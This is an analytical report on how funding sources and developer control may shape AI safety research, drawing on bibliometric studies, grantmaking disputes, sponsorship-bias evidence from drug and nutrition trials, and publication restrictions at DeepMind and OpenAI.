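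A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compared papers on generative AI by five companies and six leading American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies' safety research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while their interest in bias declined. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for keywords in eight areas where deployed AI products might hurt users or expose companies to lawsuits. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched.

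The breakdown by area is more revealing than the totals. For each area, the table gives the number of papers, adjusted for each institution's share of the authors, and that number as a percentage of all the group's generative AI papers.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
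| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, is the only large area where the companies published relatively more than the universities, by about two to one. Customers notice these failures and complain about them. The universities' share was more than twice as large for misinformation and medicine, where much of the harm falls on people other than the paying customer or is hard to trace to one product. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from commercial incentives. However, the numbers are small, and a keyword search is a crude way to identify a paper's topic.

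Universities share some of the gaps, so developers' money cannot be the whole reason for those. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or on people's relationships with them. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI safety still overlooks addiction and the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. Access to data may matter more than money, since only the companies can see how millions of people use their products day to day.

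Strauss and colleagues blame the focus on models partly on commercial motives and partly on the belief that the greatest danger comes from the models themselves and may end in human extinction. Many people who went into AI safety held that belief before any developer could pay them, so they may have chosen their topics out of conviction. There could still be a selection effect, because a company that builds models can hire people who already want to study them and has much less use for someone who wants to study its customers.

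In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Some of that gap arises because Silva counts research on harm to people and groups as ethics. Silva also did not separate the papers by funder, so the study does not show who funded the growth in safety research.

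In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used acknowledgements to track the funding of about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share that thanked a company for funding rose from under 2% around 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

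This matches one part of Holman and Bruner's model, in which funded researchers become more influential. But companies may simply be good at choosing strong researchers, and Gnewuch and Ruas did not look at safety topics. Nobody seems to have compared the questions in developer-funded AI safety studies with those in other studies of the same problem, as Fabbri's group did for industry-funded studies of obesity.

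### A single large funder's blind spots

Most philanthropic money for AI safety still comes from Coefficient Giving, whose staff have admitted that this concentration leaves blind spots for others to correct. Coefficient is expected to provide 54% of 2026 giving. If it put all of that into one approach, and every other funder split its money equally between that approach and a rival, the first approach would get 77% of the total. Coefficient spreads its grants much more widely than this, but any preference common among its staff will still affect what gets funded across the field.

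Donors' preferences also affect which questions Open Philanthropy funds. When Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, decided not to expand into new causes by default, Open Philanthropy told grantees that this ruled out one subject its staff had wanted to explore, whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. That decision need not have involved any developer's interests.

Coefficient's preferences could soon guide other people's giving as well. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Semafor expects it to be one of the two main channels for new wealth from AI companies, alongside the OpenAI Foundation.

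### Did testing crowd out other work?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks this has already happened once. After Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, he argued that people worried about AI had made a bad choice about three years earlier. They could have pressed governments to slow AI down directly, for instance by limiting the computing power companies use to train models. Most instead backed a plan to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and get companies to promise precautions if a model failed one.

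Habryka's rough sense was that about 60% of the field's talent and funding moved to plans of this kind. He saw evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research as one main part of the strategy, and work on commitments inside companies and governments as the other. One supporter of company safety policies conceded that Habryka's view of those policies had held up better than his own.

Another participant thought the estimate overstated the shift, because many people had kept working on ways to understand or reduce the risk of models acting against their developers. This person added that METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier. Someone at METR replied that the organization had not taken many experienced researchers from the field, since only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining.

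A critic then named 14 people at METR who had been around AI safety for years and would probably have found related work elsewhere. METR's side objected that some had come straight from university and that others did operations or policy rather than technical research. The METR employee also admitted to slightly overstating the original point. The two sides mostly agreed about who these people were, but disagreed about whether hiring someone who is already interested in AI safety, but not yet employed in it, takes anything away from other work.

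Coefficient's largest recent grants are not evidence that testing dominates now. The $160 million for Resolution went to alignment research, and Habryka's critic cited Redwood Research, which received $36.6 million, as an example of people who had worked on something other than testing. These grants are weak evidence about 2023 and 2024, when the shift Habryka describes would have been under way.

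Even if Habryka is right about the numbers, it is hard to attribute the shift to developers' money. METR takes none from AI companies. The plan suited developers better than an immediate slowdown, because it let them keep building until a test result justified stopping. But it also appealed to people who doubted that governments would agree to anything stronger. One defender of the policies wrote that political support had fallen well short of supporters' hopes, and that an immediate pause had attracted even less.

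### Do ties to Anthropic keep money from pause groups?

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, claims that Coefficient refuses to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reports. She has also said that Open Philanthropy gave her the runaround because it wants Anthropic to win.

Open Philanthropy's general reasons for declining grants are more ordinary. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that it declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw because its money, staff and knowledge were limited. He also argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks, such as export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, and that public argument was a small part of what was needed. A funder who believes this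 will give a protest group low priority regardless of who owns shares in Anthropic.

Muehlhauser also wrote that AI companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on basic questions, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. But he was not disinterested, since he had been on Anthropic's board until earlier that year. His view of what works could be sincere and still have been influenced by the years he spent among people who preferred to work with developers.

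When some readers doubted that grantees felt free to criticise AI companies, Muehlhauser posted about 30 links that a colleague had collected. They included posts by researchers and policy analysts, an open letter on the right of AI company employees to warn the public, and a safety scorecard that several grantees had helped to grade. A reader asked whether one of the critics, a journalist, had received money from Open Philanthropy. The colleague checked and found that two of the critics wrote for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser acknowledged the mistake.

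The list is decent evidence that a grantee could attack a developer in public without losing all support. It is much weaker evidence about Elmore's complaint, because a researcher can criticise a company's broken promises without asking the government to stop it from training models. The list also mixes criticism of different companies. Another critic of Open Philanthropy thought that grantees could safely attack OpenAI, because the funder had already fallen out with it, but took a slight risk if they attacked Anthropic. According to this critic, nobody would tell these grantees to stop, but their funding would shrink.

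Elmore's own funders complicate the charge. They include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Owning Anthropic shares evidently did not stop Tallinn, an early investor, from paying into a fund that supports a group trying to halt the company's main work. Individuals have also donated, including one who reported giving PauseAI US $90,000.

On the public evidence, Coefficient's preference for insiders' work explains its refusal at least as well as loyalty to Anthropic does. But the two explanations overlap, because grantmakers who value cooperation with developers will make friends at those companies and sometimes go to work for them, and people with friends there will find cooperation more promising. A grantmaker could act in good faith at every step and still fund very little that Anthropic would dislike.

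Anthropic's staff may give less even-handedly than Tallinn. Transformer, like the Moloch essayist, expects little of their money to go to PauseAI and more to go to testing, alignment research and pragmatic rules. It quotes Holden Karnofsky's argument for helping companies do "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Transformer also doubts that groups campaigning against AI regulation will get much, so the staff may favour groups in the middle of the debate over those at either end.

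### What grant records could settle

Published lists of grants cannot resolve either dispute because they leave out rejected applicants. Testing Elmore's charge would require Coefficient to give outside researchers its full record of applications, including the sums requested, the staff's scores and reasons, and the ties of the people who decided. Reviewers who did not know which proposals were funded could then rate each one's quality and note the actions it recommended for governments or companies.

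The most useful comparison would be between public campaigns that threaten Anthropic's business, such as those for a pause, and equally good ones that do not, such as those on biosecurity. If Coefficient rejects both at similar rates, the reason is probably its low opinion of public campaigning. If it funds the biosecurity campaigns but rejects the pause campaigns, Elmore's explanation becomes much more likely, though the staff might also just think that a pause is a bad idea.

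Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024, and Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025. If those ties had been holding back grants to pause groups, such grants should have become more common afterwards. This would be another test, but an imperfect one, because Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic in the same period and political interest in slowing AI down has grown.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund may already have better data. In 2025 its twelve recommenders scored applications to the same round, so a researcher could check whether recommenders with ties to Anthropic gave lower scores than the others to groups that advocate pausing AI development. This would avoid comparing funders that received different applications. The sample would be small, with twelve recommenders and a handful of pause groups, but several years of scores would help.

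To test Habryka's claim, funders would need to sort their grants by topic for each year since 2022, and organisations would need to report what their staff did before joining. Totals matter as well as shares. Coefficient's spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so a neglected approach could have received more money but a smaller share. If spending on other approaches fell in dollars as testing grew, or experienced staff left them for evaluators, Habryka would have a strong case that testing crowded them out.

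## Does the funder change the findings? Evidence from drugs and food

Nobody has yet measured whether AI safety studies funded by developers reach more favourable conclusions about developers than other studies. Medical researchers have made hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s, and nutrition researchers have made a few. In both fields, company-funded studies tend to favour the company. The size of the effect, how it comes about, and whether to expect it in AI are less clear.

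### How much friendlier are company-funded trials?

The usual reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and colleagues published in 2017 for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

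Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked. This figure is a risk ratio, the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. If half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 1.17 to 1.37. For the studies' overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34, with an interval from 1.19 to 1.51. The reviewers could say almost nothing about side effects, because they had only four papers and the interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, included 1, which means no difference.

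Poor methods do not explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on randomisation and on keeping track of patients, and better on blinding (hiding who is getting which treatment). A reader who checked only the usual signs of quality would often have trusted the sponsored trial more. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024), in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, point out that companies can afford closer supervision and know that regulators will inspect the work.

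The pattern also appears in recent, prominent research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials that companies funded alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, since the odds of a favourable result over an unfavourable one were about 12 to 1 in the first group and 4 to 1 in the second. When most results are favourable, an odds ratio can make the difference between groups look larger than it is. The trials that companies funded alone were only 1.15 times as likely to favour the sponsor as those with mixed funding.

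None of these counts can separate bias from good judgement. A company that pays only for trials of promising drugs will get more favourable results even without bias. To address this, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled research that compared commercially funded trials with other trials in the same meta-analysis, a statistical summary of trials on one question. The study covered 2,725 trials and divided the treatment's odds ratio in the commercial trials by its odds ratio in the rest. A result below 1 means that the commercial trials exaggerated the benefit. The overall result was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so the study found no clear effect.

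Nejstgaard and colleagues had also planned to split the studies by what they examined. For studies that simply compared commercial with other funding, the figure was 1.06, again with no clear effect. For studies of the risk that the funder had influenced the trial, it was 0.88, with an interval from 0.79 to 0.97, an average exaggeration of 12%. On this evidence, the funder's influence on the trial matters more than whether the money is commercial. Because their result differed from earlier findings, they wanted confirmation, and a larger project is under way. Its preliminary estimate for commercial funding, presented at the Peer Review Congress, was 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96. If that estimate holds up, commercial funding has a modest overall effect that the 2023 analysis was too small to detect.

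Readers can seldom tell how much influence a funder had. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* looked at 192 trials that compared cholesterol drugs with each other. Of the 95 that declared industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role, and only one of those 20 reported that the sponsor had no part in the design or analysis.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

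The most careful attempt to isolate the sponsor's effect is *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, by the economist Tamar Oostrom (2024). It compares trials that tested the same drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

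Oostrom collected 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, all of them double-blind, so that neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. She treated a drug as sponsored if its maker had paid for the trial, employed one of the authors or appeared in the authors' conflict-of-interest statements, or if the data came from the company's website. Her method is easiest to follow for paroxetine, an antidepressant tested against a placebo:

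- In trials with the maker's involvement, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved, against 31% on the placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points.
- In trials without it, 25% improved on paroxetine and 23% on the placebo, an advantage of 2 points.
- The difference between the two advantages, 14 points, is the sponsorship effect for that comparison.

The effect was positive in 31 of the 42 drug combinations she could examine this way. To average across them, she measured each drug's advantage over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in the trial, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary. The typical advantage was 0.35 standard deviations, and sponsorship added 0.17, so a drug looked about 50% more effective when its maker was involved. Its chance of coming first in its trial was also 28 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 39%.

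Timing may offer an alternative explanation, because companies run more of their trials early in a drug's life, and a drug approved partly on lucky results will look worse in later trials whoever pays for them. When Oostrom used only trials from after approval, the effect persisted but was 15% smaller. The result comes mainly from antidepressants, and she found no statistically significant effect for antipsychotics alone. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) also notes that selective reporting has been worse for antidepressants than for drugs for schizophrenia or anxiety. Her estimate therefore probably comes from an area of medicine where bias is worse than in many others.

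Oostrom found that sponsorship made a drug look 39% more effective when industry trials were compared only with government or academic ones, and 83% more effective when trials by different companies were compared with each other. Rival companies each have a drug to promote, so their trials are biased in opposite directions, whereas a university has little reason to prefer either drug.

### How a favourable result comes about

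A company can make the published evidence favor its product without inventing data. It can choose an easy comparison, leave a disappointing trial unpublished, report a different outcome from the one it planned to measure, or overstate a weak result.

#### Choosing the comparison

A new drug may beat a placebo and still be no better than the drug patients already take. Lima and colleagues discuss a survey of trials in three major medical journals, which found that industry-funded trials more often used a placebo for comparison and more often measured a stand-in, such as a laboratory value, instead of something patients care about directly. The results of such a trial can be accurate and still mislead a doctor about which drug to prescribe.

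Oostrom found that companies tested their drugs against weaker competitors. Her main estimate leaves this out because it holds the pair of drugs fixed, so the full advantage a company gets from paying for its own research may be larger than 0.17 standard deviations.

#### Leaving trials out and changing the outcome

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) traced the next two routes trial by trial. They compared the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) files on 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in journals. American drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they mean to use to support a drug's approval, and must state beforehand how they will analyse it.

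| FDA's judgement | Trials | In print as positive | In print as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The agency had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those, or 94%, appeared positive. Most of the difference came from 22 trials that the agency had not judged positive and that were never published. Another 11 that it had not judged positive were published with a positive finding in place of the company's planned main result. Nine of those articles omitted the planned result, and two gave it less prominence. Together these practices made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full record supported.

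All these trials were part of companies' applications for approval, so Turner and colleagues had no independent trials to compare them with. They could not say whether the companies had held back the bad results or the journals had rejected them. In Oostrom's sample, good results made publication much more likely for a company's own drug, but only slightly more likely for drugs without a sponsor. If editors' preference for good results were the whole explanation, both groups should have shown about the same pattern.

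She also tried to estimate how much of the sponsorship effect came from missing trials. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, her data contained results for only 23%. She filled the gap with copies of the unpublished trials she did have. Depending on how many trials she assumed were missing, the effect fell by about 50% or about 90%, both rough figures with wide margins of error. The features of trial design she could measure, such as dose, length and the patients' age, explained only about 4% of the effect, though that estimate is also very uncertain and she could not measure every feature.

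This bias has since declined. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the analysis for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, after medical journals had begun to require that trials be registered in advance. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had halved. They accurately reported all 15 positive trials. For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, journals had published both positive trials but none of the five negative ones.

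#### Wording the conclusion

Authors can also report a result correctly but overstate it in their conclusions. In six of the papers that Cochrane pooled, researchers had checked whether each study's conclusions matched its results. The two matched less often in sponsored studies (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98).

Research on statins in animals makes it unusually easy to separate a study's results from its wording. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that the drugs looked better in studies without company money. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies (95%) had favourable conclusions, against 21 of the 28 others (75%), though that difference could be due to chance. A plausible reason for the more sober measurements is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials would lose a great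 deal by overestimating a drug's benefits, whereas the conclusions are written for people outside the company.

### Drinks and sweeteners

The numbers in nutrition are more striking but much less reliable. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007) examined 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*. Two of them rated the conclusions without knowing who had paid, and a third classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions. They could compare only 76 articles, because just 111 declared any sponsorship and some of those had mixed funding.

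The odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high for articles with only industry funding as for those with none. The confidence interval ran from 1.27 to 45.73, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Lesser and colleagues summarised their estimates as "four to eight times more likely", which treats odds as if they were rates. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) gives the raw counts, which are easier to interpret. None of the 16 experiments funded only by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion about the drink, compared with 7 of the other 19. The industry-funded experiments were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to avoid an unfavourable conclusion (100% against 63%).

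Systematic reviews, which search existing research by stated rules, are a useful test because their authors have much the same studies to draw on. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) covers 17 such reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. They reached 18 conclusions, because one review treated adults and children separately. Ten of the 12 conclusions by authors without ties to food companies linked the drinks to weight gain, compared with one of the six by authors with ties. Conclusions by authors with ties were five times as likely not to link the drinks to weight gain (confidence interval 1.29 to 19.34).

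The one exception among the six had a tie to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which had no obvious reason to defend sugar. The other five had ties to Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, the sugar producer Tate & Lyle, or trade groups for sugar and drinks. None of the reviews said sugary drinks were good for people's weight. The five typically described the evidence as inconsistent or inconclusive, which is enough for a company trying to avoid a tax or a warning label.

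Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledged that the independent researchers might have been the biased ones. They thought this less likely, because the largest and best trials in children had since pointed to harm. The reviews also differed in which studies they included, and stated differences in scope explained only some of this. The selection of evidence, as well as its interpretation, may therefore have contributed to their different conclusions.

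Nicholas Chartres, Alice Fabbri and Lisa Bero pooled the available comparisons in nutrition and found that industry-sponsored studies more often reached conclusions favourable to industry, but the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. The University of Sydney's *Full extent of bias into food industry research remains unknown* (2016) says the results "suggest – but cannot establish" that sponsorship matters. The effect of sponsorship is harder to study in food than in drugs. A drug trial has one product and usually one sponsor who wants it to do well, while a nutrition study may concern a nutrient that several industries sell and that people eat with everything else.

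### The sugar industry's Harvard review

The best-known case in nutrition is documented in the sugar industry's internal papers from the 1960s, which Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz analyzed in a 2016 study. A trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation, had paid Harvard nutritionists about $50,000 in 2016 dollars to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. The foundation set the review's aim, supplied articles and saw drafts. The review appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 without disclosing the foundation's funding. It played down the evidence against sugar and blamed fat and cholesterol.

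The discovery suited other campaigners. PCRM, a doctors' group that promotes plant-based diets, presented it in *Food Industry Influence in Nutrition Research Exposed* (2016) as showing that food industry funding influences research, and also pointed to the meat and dairy industries.

Two historians, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, replied in *Science* in 2018 that the papers did not reveal a conspiracy. The Harvard researchers had already concluded that fat was the main culprit. Industry funding was normal in nutrition research at the time, and journals did not yet expect authors to disclose it. The dairy industry, which stood to lose from advice against animal fat, also funded the Harvard department.

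Both accounts could be largely true. The sugar industry may have picked scientists who already agreed with it, as the drug companies did in Holman and Bruner's case from heart medicine. But it also supplied articles and read drafts. Johns and Oppenheimer's points make it likely that the Harvard team would have blamed fat anyway, but they don't show that an unpaid review would have been as easy on sugar.

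### Does the comparison with AI hold?

AI safety researchers often cite the drug and tobacco industries as warnings, but the analogy fits only in some respects.

#### What the money pays for

A drug company usually pays for a particular trial of a particular product and often helps to design it. Jaan Tallinn's money reached METR as a grant to an organisation that does many things, most with no direct bearing on Anthropic. If Nejstgaard and colleagues are right that influence over a trial matters more than the source of the money, such grants should distort findings less than a drug company's contract does.

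Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is much closer to a drug trial, because the developer is paying for evaluation of its own models. The medical evidence is most relevant to deals like this one. The direction of the bias and the reasons for it should be similar, but the 12% figure describes treatment effects in patients and shouldn't be applied to AI evaluations.

The effect of owning shares is harder to judge. Personal financial ties to companies are common in medical research, and *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* found them among the lead researchers in 132 of 195 drug trials. Some evidence suggests that these ties matter. In Oostrom's study, the sponsorship effect fell from 0.17 to 0.15 standard deviations when she stopped counting authors' declared conflicts as sponsorship. If those ties were harmless, leaving them out should have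 made the effect larger, but the change is small enough to be noise. Lesser and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kjaergard and Als-Nielsen in which authors' financial interests were associated with biased conclusions, but their other competing interests were not.

That gives some reason to worry about a safety researcher who owns Anthropic shares, and a little less about one who only has friends there. It is little help in judging a researcher who owns no shares but depends on a donor who does, because none of these medical studies examined that longer chain from company to shareholder to grantee. That chain matters most for the money about to come from Anthropic's staff. A grantee may not know what the donor would like to hear, but a grant that pays everyone's salaries gives the donor power over the whole organisation, which a contract for a single trial does not.

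Funders probably influence findings more when more money depends on the result. Oostrom found larger sponsorship effects for drugs with larger markets, although the exaggerated results may have helped to sell those drugs. Most AI safety papers have no noticeable effect on a developer's revenue. A test that determines whether a company can release its next model affects revenue far more, so pressure on the findings should be greatest for such tests.

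#### Protocols and registers

Antidepressant trials are unusually uniform. Researchers rate patients on a standard scale, usually at about eight weeks, and count how many improved by at least half. An AI evaluator has many more choices: which version of the model to test, how hard to try to bring out dangerous behaviour, and what score counts as a failure. With each choice, a researcher can, without meaning to, pick the option that gives the more welcome result.

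In social media research, such choices can determine which results count as significant. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the statistical standards in different studies of Meta's platforms. In company research on benefits to users' well-being, Meta accepted results that would occur by chance less than 10% of the time if there were no real effect. A joint study with academics on the 2020 election was stricter because it corrected for the number of outcomes tested. It measured a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The probability of such a result occurring by chance, if there were no real effect, was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers treated the drop as not significant, although it would have met the standard Meta used for benefits.

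The correction was good practice, and nothing suggests that anyone chose it to protect Meta. But readers cannot assume that companies apply the same standard to favorable and unfavorable results in their research. Medicine still has this problem too, but the FDA's files at least gave Turner and colleagues a record of what each company had planned to measure.

AI has no comparable list of studies that researchers have started. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that journals publishing research on technology products do not usually require registration. Nobody can count the unpublished tests, so an AI version of Turner's table would have an empty last column. Missing trials are the part of the medical evidence that should worry AI researchers most. They explained much of the sponsorship effect in Oostrom's data, and AI developers can leave out a test without anyone knowing it took place.

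Even sorting published work by funder would be difficult. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received money or fellowships from the company, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since some recipients may have published nothing and others several papers. Still, a study that relied on such acknowledgements would count some funded papers as independent and underestimate the effect of sponsorship.

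A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so few people can afford to repeat one. Repeating a test on a public AI model usually costs far less, and a sceptic can do it within days if the researchers have shared their methods. Mistakes and exaggerations about public models should therefore be found sooner than those in medicine. This doesn't apply to models that a developer uses only internally.

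#### Control of the thing studied

Oostrom could compare sponsors because different sponsors had tested the same drugs. Once a drug is on sale, a rival company or a health ministry can run its own trial, and the maker cannot quietly alter the drug halfway through. An AI developer can update its model or change its safeguards during a study, and it can restrict who may test the model.

Something similar happened during Meta's election research. While the joint study was under way, the company introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced how much of it people saw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say the researchers did not disclose this when they published. They compare it to filtering a factory's smoke only while someone is measuring it. Meta had a good reason to limit harmful posts around an election, but as a result the study described a platform that was safer than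 usual.

A developer's control over access to its models also makes it harder to separate funded from independent research. An academic who takes no money from the developer may still need its permission to study a model, and may fear losing that permission. If so, both funded and unfunded researchers would soften their findings, and a comparison between them would show little difference. A small measured sponsorship effect would therefore be much less reassuring in AI than in medicine.

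#### Funders who may want alarm

In most of this research, the sponsor's preferred answer is obvious. It is less clear in AI, where Sacks suspects donors of paying for alarm and the Moloch essayist suspects them of paying for reassurance.

Sponsors in food research can also gain from bad news about a competitor's product, as a dairy group might from a study that found soft drinks harmful. Lesser and colleagues allowed for this. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* gives a clearer example in reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight. Results favoured the drinks in three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry, and in one of the 23 without industry sponsors. All the reviews funded by competing industries reached unfavourable conclusions. The numbers are very small, but they fit Oostrom's finding that the effect is largest between rivals.

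The medical and nutritional evidence suggests that findings tend to favour the sponsor's interests, which alarming results can sometimes serve, so it doesn't particularly support either Sacks or the essayist. But this evidence is about commercial interests, and Sacks is mostly complaining about donors' beliefs. Coefficient Giving may fund research on catastrophic risk because its staff believe the risk is real. Most studies of sponsorship would class a foundation like that as independent and use research it funds as part of the baseline for measuring bias, so they can't show whether that research is itself biased.

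Lesser and colleagues argued that personal convictions do less damage than money because scientists can make careers by either supporting or demolishing a theory, so their biases tend to cancel out across a field. This argument holds if people with opposing convictions can all find funding. It is weaker in AI safety, where one grantmaker supplies more than half of the philanthropic money.

Comparing developers avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose several groups run the same test on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of the groups have donors who own Anthropic shares. A group generally inclined toward alarm would be harsher on both companies. If the groups with those donors were consistently gentler on Anthropic's models, relative to OpenAI's, than the other groups were, there would be good reason to suspect that the money had influenced them.

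## What AI developers let researchers see and publish

A developer can withhold a finding from the public without altering it. Its own staff usually need permission to publish. To see confidential material, outside evaluators sign agreements that limit what they can publish. Researchers who use only public information need no permission, even if one of the developer's shareholders funds them, though they may worry about getting their next grant.

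### What staff can publish

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025. The Financial Times, drawing on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI also had to wait six months so that competitors could not benefit from them. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and that the update would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

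Delaying a paper that a rival could copy is ordinary commercial caution, and six months is not very long. The new process is more worrying because it reportedly made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in Google's products. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said that DeepMind held back both research in which Google's models did worse than others and research on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to look good would have published the research on OpenAI's models, so if both claims are right, DeepMind may have been trying to avoid trouble of any kind. That would be just as bad for outsiders who want to know how models fail.

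Publication rules can also change who works at a developer. Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI researchers' careers, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in spring 2023, but only about two by summer 2026. Zeki's founder thinks the new rules contributed to the drop. But staff who spoke to Nolan also blamed low morale, rivals' cash offers and shares in companies that had not yet gone public, so the effect of the rules is unknown. If the people who care most about publishing do leave, those who stay will be more comfortable with the limits and would report fewer complaints in a survey.

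#### Departures from OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AGI, left in 2024 partly because he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its research from so many angles, that he could not write about everything he thought important. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage accepted that a company may reasonably limit what its researchers publish, and he had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he wrote, "For me the constraints have become too much." He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work, which makes him a more convincing witness than someone with a grievance. However, he describes a slow and cautious review process and does not identify any particular finding that OpenAI suppressed.

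When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, he told colleagues that its economic research team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED, which broke the story, reported that at least two people had quit because OpenAI had become reluctant to publish bad news about AI's effect on the economy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the team's head reported to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public and government relations. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in a memo to staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. Futurism's *Closed Book* also covers the memo.

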